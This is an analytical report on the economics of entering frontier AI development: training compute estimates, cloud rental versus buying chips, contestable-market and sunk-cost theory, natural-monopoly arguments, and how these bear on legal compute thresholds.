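# Entry barriers to frontier AI training and the reach of compute thresholds

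## The question and the quantities behind it

Developers create the most capable AI models by running a learning procedure on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They do not have to own the chips. Cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell access to them, rent chips out by the hour or under longer contracts, so a new developer can start training without first building a data centre. One line of argument holds that this opens the field to small firms and that the law will overlook them. It has four links:

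1. Renting turns a capital cost into a running cost.
2. A developer that rents has less sunk cost, meaning money it cannot get back if it leaves the market, and so small firms enter.
3. The entrants train models close to the best ones.
4. Legal thresholds on training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) or on hardware miss these entrants.

The price of hardware makes the starting point plausible. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the chips, servers and networking used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to acquire. They put the value this hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity, at about $40 million. Renting the hardware for that run would cost much closer to $40 million than to $800 million, although estimates based on public cloud prices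 were on average about twice as high as those from the team's own method.

Model thresholds are limits on the compute used to train a single model. Lawmakers use them to pick out models that deserve scrutiny while sparing developers who cannot afford large runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls this an "initial filter." Hardware thresholds apply to the possession of a large computing cluster, whatever its owner runs on it, and help a government see who could train such a model.

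Each link can hold or fail separately. A firm that rents may still have to sign a contract for several years or pay for failed experiments. Cheap entry may bring in firms that never build models close to the best, because the leaders keep raising their spending. A newcomer that does get close may need so much compute that it exceeds the legal threshold. Thresholds could also miss capable models even if no small firm entered, for instance if a large company trained an efficient model using less compute than the threshold.

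### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input text into a prediction. Training adjusts these parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm corrects the parameters when the predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference for comparing them.

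Post-training then makes the resulting base model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer without a human grader.

Post-training used to take little compute, but its share is growing, so a count that covers only pre-training leaves out more of the total. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model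 R1 on post-training.

### Why more compute has meant more capability

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures a total, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. With more compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters on more data, and both reduce the error in its predictions. The error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues describe a strong correlation between pre-training compute and prediction error. Users care more about performance on tasks, and there the paper describes a weak correlation with average performance over many tasks and no reliable one with performance on a single task.

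*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how compute, release date and developer relate to a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top-scoring models, but only about a third of the differences in score across all 809. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold over the period.

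Compute therefore matters most for a firm that wants to lead, and much less for one content to reach a level others have already reached. But the study rests mainly on one benchmark, and it derives compute from parameter counts and training data, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a curve of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved as an S-shaped function of compute:

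R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the plateau, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau is usually far beyond the reach of developers with limited compute. In their range, a simpler rule fits well, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. A firm with little compute can therefore keep improving its model, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much compute as the one before. Forecasts from these curves were reliable only up to about twice the compute in the fitted data, and were less reliable for coding and planning.

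The biggest training run does not always produce the best model. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4's. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. This comparison is uncertain because Epoch grades both compute figures "speculative", which, according to its *Estimation* guide, allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. The broad trend is more certain. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold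 a year since 2020.

### From chips to FLOP

Anyone who knows the hardware behind a training run can estimate its compute from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

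An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the common format for training. At 40% utilisation, one H100 running for one hour (one GPU-hour, the unit in which providers rent out compute) yields 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 7 million GPU-hours, which is what 3,200 chips deliver in 90 days. The same conversion puts Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models into hardware terms, as if each developer had used H100s at 40% utilisation:

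| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China, 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | 1,900 |
| Reference run | 10²⁵ | 7 million | 3,200 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | 6,800 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | 21,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 160,000 |

A renter's bill depends heavily on utilisation. The reference run takes 14 million GPU-hours at 20% utilisation and fewer than 5 million at 60%. Shorter number formats also lower the bill, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Neither saving changes the FLOP count, so a skilled team can make a run cheaper without changing where it falls relative to a legal threshold.

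A second method needs no information about hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues call usual. An example in the European Commission's guidelines, which the trade publication PPC Land reported, equates 370,000 H100-hours with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This implies a utilisation of about 49%, near the top of Epoch's range.

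All these figures cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. On that basis, a firm planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can expect to need 8 to 28 million GPU-hours in total. The estimate draws on models from 2020 to 2022 and may now be too low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with modest budgets, use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

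### Who supplies rented compute

Large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out AI chips alongside ordinary computing services, while specialist GPU clouds, notably CoreWeave, concentrate on AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and in 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on it and Anthropic $6.8 billion. Renting therefore gives newcomers no special advantage, though the terms differ, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts. Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, both rent chips to Anthropic while training competing models.

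Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 3,200 chips in the reference run would be 0.2% of that. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date, though much of the rest serves other purposes and may not be for rent.

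### Frontier, near-frontier and small

In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Cottier and colleagues instead call a model "frontier" if it ranks among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. That works for a study of costs, but here it would settle the question by definition, because no developer with little compute could ever reach such a frontier. A near-frontier model matches what the frontier could do some months earlier, and the term means little unless the number of months is specified.

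Estimates of how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones depend on the measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September. Epoch AI also calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from four to 14. The 8-point gap does not convert neatly into four months, because it would take about seven months to close at the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI gives as 14 points a year.

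None of these is a measure of small firms. Alibaba publishes open-weight models, and so does OpenAI.

Defining a small developer takes two measures, yearly compute budget and revenue. Epoch AI calls a developer "compute-poor" if it has around ten times less compute than those at the frontier, and the same ratio can be applied to both measures. With Anthropic's 2025 figures as the reference, a small developer is one that spent less than about $680 million on compute that year and took in less than about $450 million in revenue. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are well under the compute limit, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the two combined. These limits are generous and include firms with very different resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm near the top of the range could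 perhaps afford that once a year, but a start-up with a few million dollars could not.

A firm can also rank high on one measure and low on the other. A start-up with rich investors may have a very large compute budget and almost no sales, while a big retailer with a small AI team has high revenue and a small compute budget. The compute budget determines what a firm can train. Revenue affects how long it can keep paying for new models, and some laws use it to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

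## What makes a market open to entry

Renting chips helps small firms enter only if the cost of buying chips kept them out. Contestability theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, explains why that cost might deter them. Firms hesitate to enter a market if they would lose money by leaving it again. Without that risk, even a single dominant firm would have to price as if it had competitors. This result holds only under strict conditions, and AI developers meet few of them.

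### Two definitions of a barrier

*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares the two definitions of a barrier to entry that dominate the antitrust literature. Under Joe Bain's definition, a barrier is high if established firms can keep prices well above the lowest achievable average cost in the long run without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a newcomer must bear and that firms already in the industry do not. If every developer has to spend $100 million to train a competitive model, the expense is not a barrier under Stigler's definition, because the incumbents paid it too, but it is one under Bain's if it lets incumbents keep their prices high.

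A small model in Schmalensee's paper illustrates the difference. Customers buy Q = 1 − P units at price P. Production costs nothing once a firm has entered, but entry costs F, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves. After entry, firms compete as Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles where everything sells. With one incumbent and N entrants, each firm earns 1/(N + 2)² before subtracting its entry cost, so a single entrant earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

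If the entry cost F is 0.12, no firm enters and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price of 0.50. If F is 0.11, one firm enters and the price falls to 0.33. If the incumbent paid the same F, Stigler would find no barrier at either level, but what the incumbent paid doesn't affect a newcomer's decision to enter.

Bain's definition is therefore more useful for predicting whether small firms will enter. Stigler's isolates the disadvantages of arriving late. For example, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that new AI developers often have to hire people away from the market leaders and pay them a premium.

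Neither definition specifies whether the cost must be sunk or merely fixed, meaning that it does not depend on how much a firm sells. Many fixed costs are only partly sunk. A developer that buys a computing cluster can resell the chips, so only the loss in their value is sunk, whereas money spent on a failed training run is sunk entirely. Fixed costs create economies of scale, because a firm with more sales spreads the same outlay over them and so has lower average costs. Economies of scale do not by themselves protect large firms from newcomers.

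### Contestable markets and hit-and-run entry

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory in a 1982 book, *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, summarised it. A market is contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. "Free" does not mean cheap here. It means that newcomers are at no disadvantage, which requires three things:

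- Entrants can use the same technology at the same cost as incumbents, and customers consider their product just as good.
- Entrants that leave can recover what they spent on entering, apart from normal wear and use.
- Entrants can come in, sell and get out before incumbents change their prices.

Under these conditions, a high price attracts what Baumol calls hit-and-run entry. A newcomer sets a slightly lower price, takes the incumbent's customers, and leaves with its profit once the incumbent responds. The incumbent can prevent this only by charging a price that leaves no excess profit.

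Whether such a raid pays depends on a simple comparison:

monthly margin × months before the incumbent reprices > sunk part of the outlay

Suppose a newcomer spends $60 million to enter and earns a margin of $10 million a month while the incumbent's old price stands. If the incumbent takes three months to respond, the newcomer collects $30 million. It loses $30 million overall if its whole outlay is sunk. If only 30% is sunk, it gives up $18 million on leaving and comes out $12 million ahead. With the same outlay and margin, the time a newcomer needs to break even shrinks in line with the sunk share:

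| Sunk share of $60 million | Loss on exit | Time needed before the incumbent reprices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 million | 6 months |
| 50% | $30 million | 3 months |
| 30% | $18 million | 54 days |
| 10% | $6 million | 18 days |
| 0.5% | $0.3 million | about 1 day |

An entrant benefits exactly as much from halving the sunk share of its investment, the part it cannot recover on exit, as from doubling the time the incumbent takes to respond. A market where firms can change prices overnight is therefore contestable only if almost none of the investment is sunk.

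Baumol concluded that, in the ideal case, no firm earns more than a normal profit or wastes resources, since either would let a newcomer undercut it. With two or more sellers, the price of each product equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Tye, in a paper for a transport research conference, describes a "contestable monopolist", a firm with fixed costs but no sunk ones, which serves the whole market at the lowest possible cost and still cannot overcharge. High concentration and a long absence of new entrants could then be signs of good behaviour, and breaking up such a firm would only raise costs.

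Baumol wrote that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and he offered perfect contestability mainly as a benchmark. The practical question is how quickly the result weakens as a market moves away from that benchmark.

### How small a sunk cost can keep firms out

Economists doubted the assumptions of contestable market theory from the start. *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* (Amavilah, 2012), first written as a graduate seminar paper, summarizes the early reactions. It reports that Michael Spence and William Brock questioned all three assumptions: that every firm has the same technology, that entrants have no sunk costs, and that incumbents respond more slowly than entrants move.

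Martin Weitzman argued in 1983 that without sunk costs there are no real economies of scale. Suppose a factory is efficient only when it makes 1,000 units a day, and a small firm can sell just 100. If the firm could take on the factory and give it up at no loss, it could run the factory one day in ten, store the output, and sell it over the following days. Its unit cost would match that of a firm ten times its size. So where size brings an advantage, some cost must be sunk. The argument applies to goods that can be stored, but not to services such as airline flights.

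Training a model fits Weitzman's point rather well. A developer that rents ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time pays about the same, because the bill depends on total compute. Once the run is over, the developer cannot return the computation. The main economy of scale in AI models comes from spreading this bill over many users, so it depends on a cost that is sunk even when the hardware cost is not.

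Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, found that any sunk cost, however small, protects an incumbent if fierce price competition follows entry. If two firms have identical products and identical unit costs, each undercuts the other until the price equals unit cost, a pattern known as Bertrand competition. The entrant then earns no profit to cover its entry cost. It can foresee this, so it stays out, and the incumbent charges the full monopoly price. An entry cost of one dollar would be enough to keep a rival out of a market with $100 million of monopoly profit.

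A newcomer decides whether to enter a market based on the profits it expects after entry, so high profits today do not attract it if they will vanish when it arrives. Fiercer competition after entry therefore weakens the threat of entry. In Stiglitz's model, a subsidy covering the entry cost would solve this problem, as would a legal minimum price that left both firms a small margin, though he was not convinced that either policy was desirable in general.

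Short-lived investment does not make a market much more open to entry either. In another version of Stiglitz's model, a production facility lasts a fixed time, and a rival could take over the market by entering shortly before it wears out. The incumbent anticipates this and builds a replacement early. It spends some of its monopoly profit on the extra building, and customers still pay the monopoly price. The result holds even if a facility lasts only a month. AI models also lose their value quickly, but the model implies that this does not give newcomers regular openings as long as the leader always has its next product ready first.

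Defenders of contestability replied that incumbents cannot always cut prices at once. Stiglitz worked out what happens if they need a time L to respond. A newcomer that can earn a profit of π per year in the meantime enters if

π × (1 − e^(−rL)) / r > ε

where r is the interest rate and ε is the sunk cost. When L is short, the left side is close to π × L, which is the comparison in the hit-and-run example. Stiglitz accepted the logic but thought long price lags implausible. A firm can change a price faster than it can build a plant, and it can promise customers in advance to match any rival's offer.

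A stronger reply is that competition after entry often isn't cutthroat. If products differ, or if firms compete on quantity as in Cournot's model, an entrant keeps some margin, so a small sunk cost doesn't keep everyone out. Stiglitz agreed, but pointed out that prices stay above cost even after entry in these cases. His one-dollar barrier and perfect contestability are both extreme cases. Real markets fall between them, depending on how similar the products are and how quickly prices move.

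Experimental and industry evidence for contestability theory is mixed. Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984), in *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, ran laboratory markets in which one seller could serve everyone at the lowest cost and sunk costs were neither zero nor prohibitive. Sunk costs weakened the support for strong versions of the theory, and the markets developed in many different ways. Kessides and Tang, in *Sunk Costs, Market Contestability, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, found that firms are more similar in size in industries with low sunk costs. This supports the theory's prediction that firms of an inefficient size cannot survive, but it is weaker evidence on whether the threat of entry holds prices down.

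Uncertainty gives sunk costs a further effect, which does not depend on price wars or economies of scale. In another of Schmalensee's models, a small firm pays F to enter and only then learns its unit cost. If the cost turns out too high, it leaves and recovers whatever part of F is not sunk. Suppose F is 0.5 and the unit cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Firms then stop entering once the price has fallen to these levels:

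| Sunk share of F | Price at which entry stops |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The first tenth of the sunk share accounts for more than half of the rise. AI developers face a similar gamble, since they learn how good a model is only after paying for much of its training. With these numbers, an arrangement that cut the sunk share from 100% to 50% would hardly make entry more attractive, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last tenth. Although sunk costs discourage firms from entering, Schmalensee does not call them an antitrust barrier, because the price would return to the same level even if all the incumbents merged.

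### Contracts with customers

An entrant can avoid the price war by signing up customers before it spends anything. *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market* (Stefanadis, 1998) develops this argument, which Baumol, Panzar and Willig made in 1983. If the contracts last as long as the sunk investment, the entrant can recover its money whatever the incumbent charges. In the earlier example, six-month contracts with a $10 million monthly margin would cover the $60 million outlay, even if it were fully sunk. Incumbents would then have to offer equally good terms, and the market would be contestable again. Shorter contracts keep the price below the monopoly level but above cost.

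Critics objected that few industries use contracts of that length. Stefanadis replied that the threat of such contracts can be enough to keep a monopolist's prices low. In his model, customers and a monopolist deal repeatedly, and long-term contracts cost more to arrange than ordinary sales. The monopolist keeps its everyday prices low so that customers do not sign contracts with a rival, and the two sides share the savings from avoiding those contracts.

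His main example comes from American railways. By some estimates, 90% of rail customers in the late 1990s each depended on a single railway, and some complained of rates 20% to 30% above a competitive level. A few built their own track to reach a rival line. Houston Lighting & Power, an electricity company, spent $24 million on a ten-mile connection. After customers had completed more than a dozen such lines, railways began offering lower rates and better service to discourage others. The threat to build worked much less well for customers too small to carry it out.

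Stiglitz doubted that contracts could make the theory hold. Finding customers and negotiating with them costs money that a firm cannot recover, and in his model even a small unrecoverable cost matters. Contracts can also favour the incumbent, because customers who have already signed with it are not available to a newcomer. Contracts for research-intensive products are also hard to write, since nobody can fully specify a product that does not exist yet, or its delivery date and price. A new AI developer would face this problem because it cannot tell customers before training exactly what its model will be able to do. Customers also have little reason to commit when better models appear every few months.

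### The airline case

Airlines seemed the industry most likely to fit the theory. An aircraft is expensive, but a carrier can lease it, sell it or move it to another route, so little of its cost is sunk. The theory therefore predicted that fares would be close to cost even on a route with only one carrier, because any other airline could enter and undercut the incumbent. United Airlines argued at Civil Aeronautics Board hearings in 1983 that airline markets were contestable.

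According to Stiglitz, airline fares typically fell very quickly after a new carrier entered a route and rose quickly after one left. If the threat of entry had already held fares near cost, actual entry would have lowered them little. Because fares fell so quickly, a newcomer also could not count on a period of easy profit at the old fares. Some observers thought that airlines that held their fares steady did so only because they feared antitrust prosecution, in which case entrants owed their time to profit at the old fares to antitrust law.

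Leasing also left other sunk costs in place. A new carrier had to advertise and work out its routes and schedules, and it could not resell this work if it withdrew. Stiglitz offers these points as general observations, without fare data, so they show that making the most expensive equipment easy to hire is not enough to make a market contestable, but not how far fares were above cost. AI developers who rent chips are in much the same position as airlines that lease planes.

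### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

Contestability theory treats the cost of entry as given, but John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) observes that firms choose part of it themselves. When a company makes its product more attractive by spending more on research or advertising, its rivals must spend more too. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, in contrast to an exogenous one such as the cost of building the smallest workable factory.

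The exogenous case gives a useful formula. Let customers spend a fixed total S on a product, so that the price is P = S/Q when firms together produce Q. Each of N identical firms has a unit cost of c and a sunk cost of σ, and they compete as in Cournot's model. A firm producing q earns

S × q/Q − c × q

It expands until one more unit adds nothing to this sum. Since all N firms do the same, the price settles at P = c × N/(N − 1), and each firm sells S × (N − 1)/(c × N²) units. Its margin per unit is c/(N − 1), so its profit before the sunk cost is

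S/N²

New firms enter until this profit only just covers σ. Setting S/N² equal to σ gives

N = √(S/σ)

The square root appears because a new firm takes sales from the others and also lowers the price of what they still sell. A market therefore has to grow fourfold to hold twice as many firms. If the market size S is $100 million and the sunk cost σ is $1 million, there is room for ten firms. If the market then grows tenfold, to $1 billion, while the sunk cost grows a hundredfold, to $100 million, there is room for only √10, or about three.

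Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier AI systems roughly tripled each year over 15 years. They conclude that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. A growing market can support more developers, but revenue would also have to triple every year to keep their number constant. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether spending or revenue would rise faster.

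When firms choose their own sunk costs, a larger market gives them a reason to spend more, since a better product then wins more sales. A simple version of Sutton's model shows where this leads. Let u be the quality of a product, measured by what customers will pay for a unit, and let the sunk cost F of reaching it rise in proportion to u^γ. A large γ means that quality is expensive to improve. A firm with quality v, facing N − 1 rivals with quality u, earns

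S × [1 − 1/(1/(N − 1) + v/u)]²

Each firm raises its quality until a further 1% would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γF. Free entry again makes F equal to S/N². Putting the two conditions together gives

γ = 2(N − 1)²/N

Market size has dropped out. In a small market, firms pay only the minimum sunk cost and their number grows with S, but once they start to compete on quality the number stops growing. Further growth in the market goes into higher spending by the same few firms. How many there are depends on how expensive quality is:

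| Firms the market can hold | γ | Cost of doubling quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 6 times as much |
| 5 | 6.4 | 84 times as much |
| 7 | 10.3 | 1,250 times as much |
| 10 | 16.2 | 75,000 times as much |

When the cost of improving a product rises steeply, the market has room for more firms, because a leader gains little by outspending the rest. Improving AI models through compute alone is expensive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If customers valued models in proportion to that performance, the market could hold seven firms or more. But they may not, because a slightly more reliable model can be worth far more to a customer if it can finish a job that the next best model cannot. In that case, γ is lower and the market holds fewer firms.

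### Training takes months, repricing a day

AI developers fail the timing condition for hit-and-run entry by a wide margin. A newcomer has to hire staff and run experiments before starting a final training run, which itself lasts weeks or months. But an incumbent that sells access to its model over the internet can change its price in a day. Using the figures in the earlier example, a newcomer facing a one-day response could afford to lose only about $0.3 million of its $60 million outlay, or roughly half a percent.

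Prices have also behaved much as in Stiglitz's model. Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading developers in late 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, with prices that many observers said barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. A firm considering entry should expect little margin from which to recover its training costs.

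Yet by November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. If Stiglitz's argument held literally, most of them would have stayed away. Korinek and Vipra explain that these firms entered because of what they hoped to earn later. In the early years of internet platforms, many companies accepted heavy losses because each hoped to be among the few survivors and charge monopoly prices afterwards. An entrant with that aim does not need an easy exit, but it needs investors who will fund years of losses, and small firms rarely have them.

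Korinek and Vipra also say that the rapid rise of xAI shows how contestable the market is for anyone willing to spend enough. They use the word more loosely than Baumol does, because xAI's rise shows that a rich newcomer can catch up with the leaders, but not that it could recover its money if it left.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists and lawyers expect AI to end up with one or very few suppliers. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Tejas Narechania made this case for machine learning in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), and he and Ganesh Sitaraman extended it to AI policy in 2024. Goldstein and Salib quote the central argument, that training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query keeps falling as use grows. Proposed remedies include regulating AI companies'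 rates and products, as governments do with utilities, and funding a public alternative.

Korinek and Vipra reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion. They describe pre-training as a large fixed cost, fine-tuning as a smaller fixed cost for each area of use, and running the model as a low variable cost. These costs create large economies of scale, and the rising cost of frontier models adds what they call a growing force towards natural monopoly. Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined the same question in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*.

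Narechania's passage and Korinek and Vipra's cost breakdown are both about fixed cost, but neither separates out the part that a failed entrant could recover. In contestability theory, that part determines whether a natural monopolist can overcharge. If fixed costs were high but recoverable, a single supplier would be the cheapest arrangement but would still be exposed to new entrants. The argument for regulation therefore also depends on the claim that much of the cost of training is sunk, which is easy to defend for the run itself but harder for the hardware.

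Goldstein and Salib accept that training costs are high and marginal costs are low, but argue that whether a fixed cost is large depends on the size of the market. They estimate, from outside speculation, that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion. They put the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models at around $5 billion and the company's revenue at more than $10 billion. In their view, an investment on that scale does not shut competitors out of such a large market.

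Goldstein and Salib's figures support a narrower claim than the title of their essay. If each firm has a fixed cost of $1 billion and the same constant cost per query, one firm is always cheaper than two, however large the market. In their example, splitting the market would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion. The market is therefore still a natural monopoly by definition, unless firms run into capacity limits or customers want different products. The duplicated fixed cost matters less in a larger market, however. A one-sixth increase in total cost may be worth accepting for the sake of competition, especially if competition speeds up innovation, as Goldstein and Salib believe.

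With the same figures, S at $10 billion and σ at $1 billion, Sutton's formula gives a market with room for about three firms. The result depends heavily on which costs count as sunk. If including experiments and failed runs raises σ to $4 billion, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues estimated for development as a whole, the number falls below two. Goldstein and Salib also argue that following the frontier some months behind costs far less than leading it, which would leave room for many more firms at that level.

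User data is the other main reason to expect concentration. Narechania argues that a popular product collects more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib respond that reinforcement learning has made such data much less important, since developers now improve models mainly by having them solve problems in purpose-built environments. They add that the earlier studies, including RAND's and Korinek and Vipra's, came out before this change was clear. Korinek and Vipra had already called network effects significantly weaker in AI than on internet platforms. They were more concerned that the developer with the best internal model would use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. Goldstein and Salib's point about user data does not address that concern.

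The two papers also differ on how similar the products are. Korinek and Vipra treat the leading models of late 2024 as close substitutes because, in users' votes, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the runner-up. Goldstein and Salib stress that some people prefer one model's style, or find one better at coding and another at mathematics, and may pay for several. If they are right, price competition is weaker than in Stiglitz's model, and a newcomer can hope to recover some of its sunk cost. But a small firm that survives by being different, for instance by serving one industry or language well, may be far from the frontier in general ability.

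## What renting compute changes and what stays sunk

A developer that rents chips for one training run needs much less money than one that buys them. The renter may still lose as much or more, because a buyer can sell the chips afterwards, while a renter is left with only the model. Renting helps most when a firm cannot raise the purchase price or cannot bear the risk that the chips fall in value. How much it helps depends on contract length, rental prices, and whether a small firm can get a large cluster at all.

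### Renting or buying for three training runs

In mid-October 2026, customers of specialist GPU clouds paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes this figure from an index of completed rentals weighted by volume. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $19 million at that price.

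The purchase price is less certain. According to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market summary from early December, a cloud company earns back the cost of a B200 in about nine months. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's. At the quoted rent of $8.92 an hour, nine months of uninterrupted use would bring in about $59,000. The H100 is older and slower, so the table below assumes an illustrative round figure of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server and the network.

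| Final run | GPU-hours | Rent at $2.74 | Chips for 90 days | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | $1.9 million | 320 | $13 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | 3,200 | $130 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $190 million | 32,000 | $1.3 billion |

On these assumptions, renting cuts the money a developer needs for the run by a factor of almost seven, or about five at $30,000 per chip.

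A buyer also needs somewhere to put the chips. *Adding It Up*, an analysis of company filings by the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the costs of a site that IREN, a company that builds AI data centres, built for Microsoft. IREN paid $29 million per megawatt for the servers and $14–16 million per megawatt for the data centre around them. At those prices, a developer that built its own site would spend about half as much on the data centre as on the servers. It could instead lease space in someone else's building, but Burch and Margulies (2026) found in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that almost every such site in the United States and Canada was fully booked.

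### What a buyer can get back

Suppose a developer buys the 3,200 chips, trains its model in 90 days and then sells them. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer hardware improves, about 28% a year. Over 90 days the chips would lose just under 8%, or $10 million. Borrowing the whole price at 10% a year would add $3 million in interest, bringing the developer's loss to $13 million plus the cost of power, space and staff. The renter pays $19 million and gets none of it back.

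In a steady market, buying chips and reselling them may cost less than renting. But if the chips sell for 35% less than they cost, the buyer loses about $48 million, including interest. Buying and renting cost the same when the chips lose about 12% of their price, before counting power and space. A renter pays a premium to avoid the risk of a low resale price and the need to raise $130 million.
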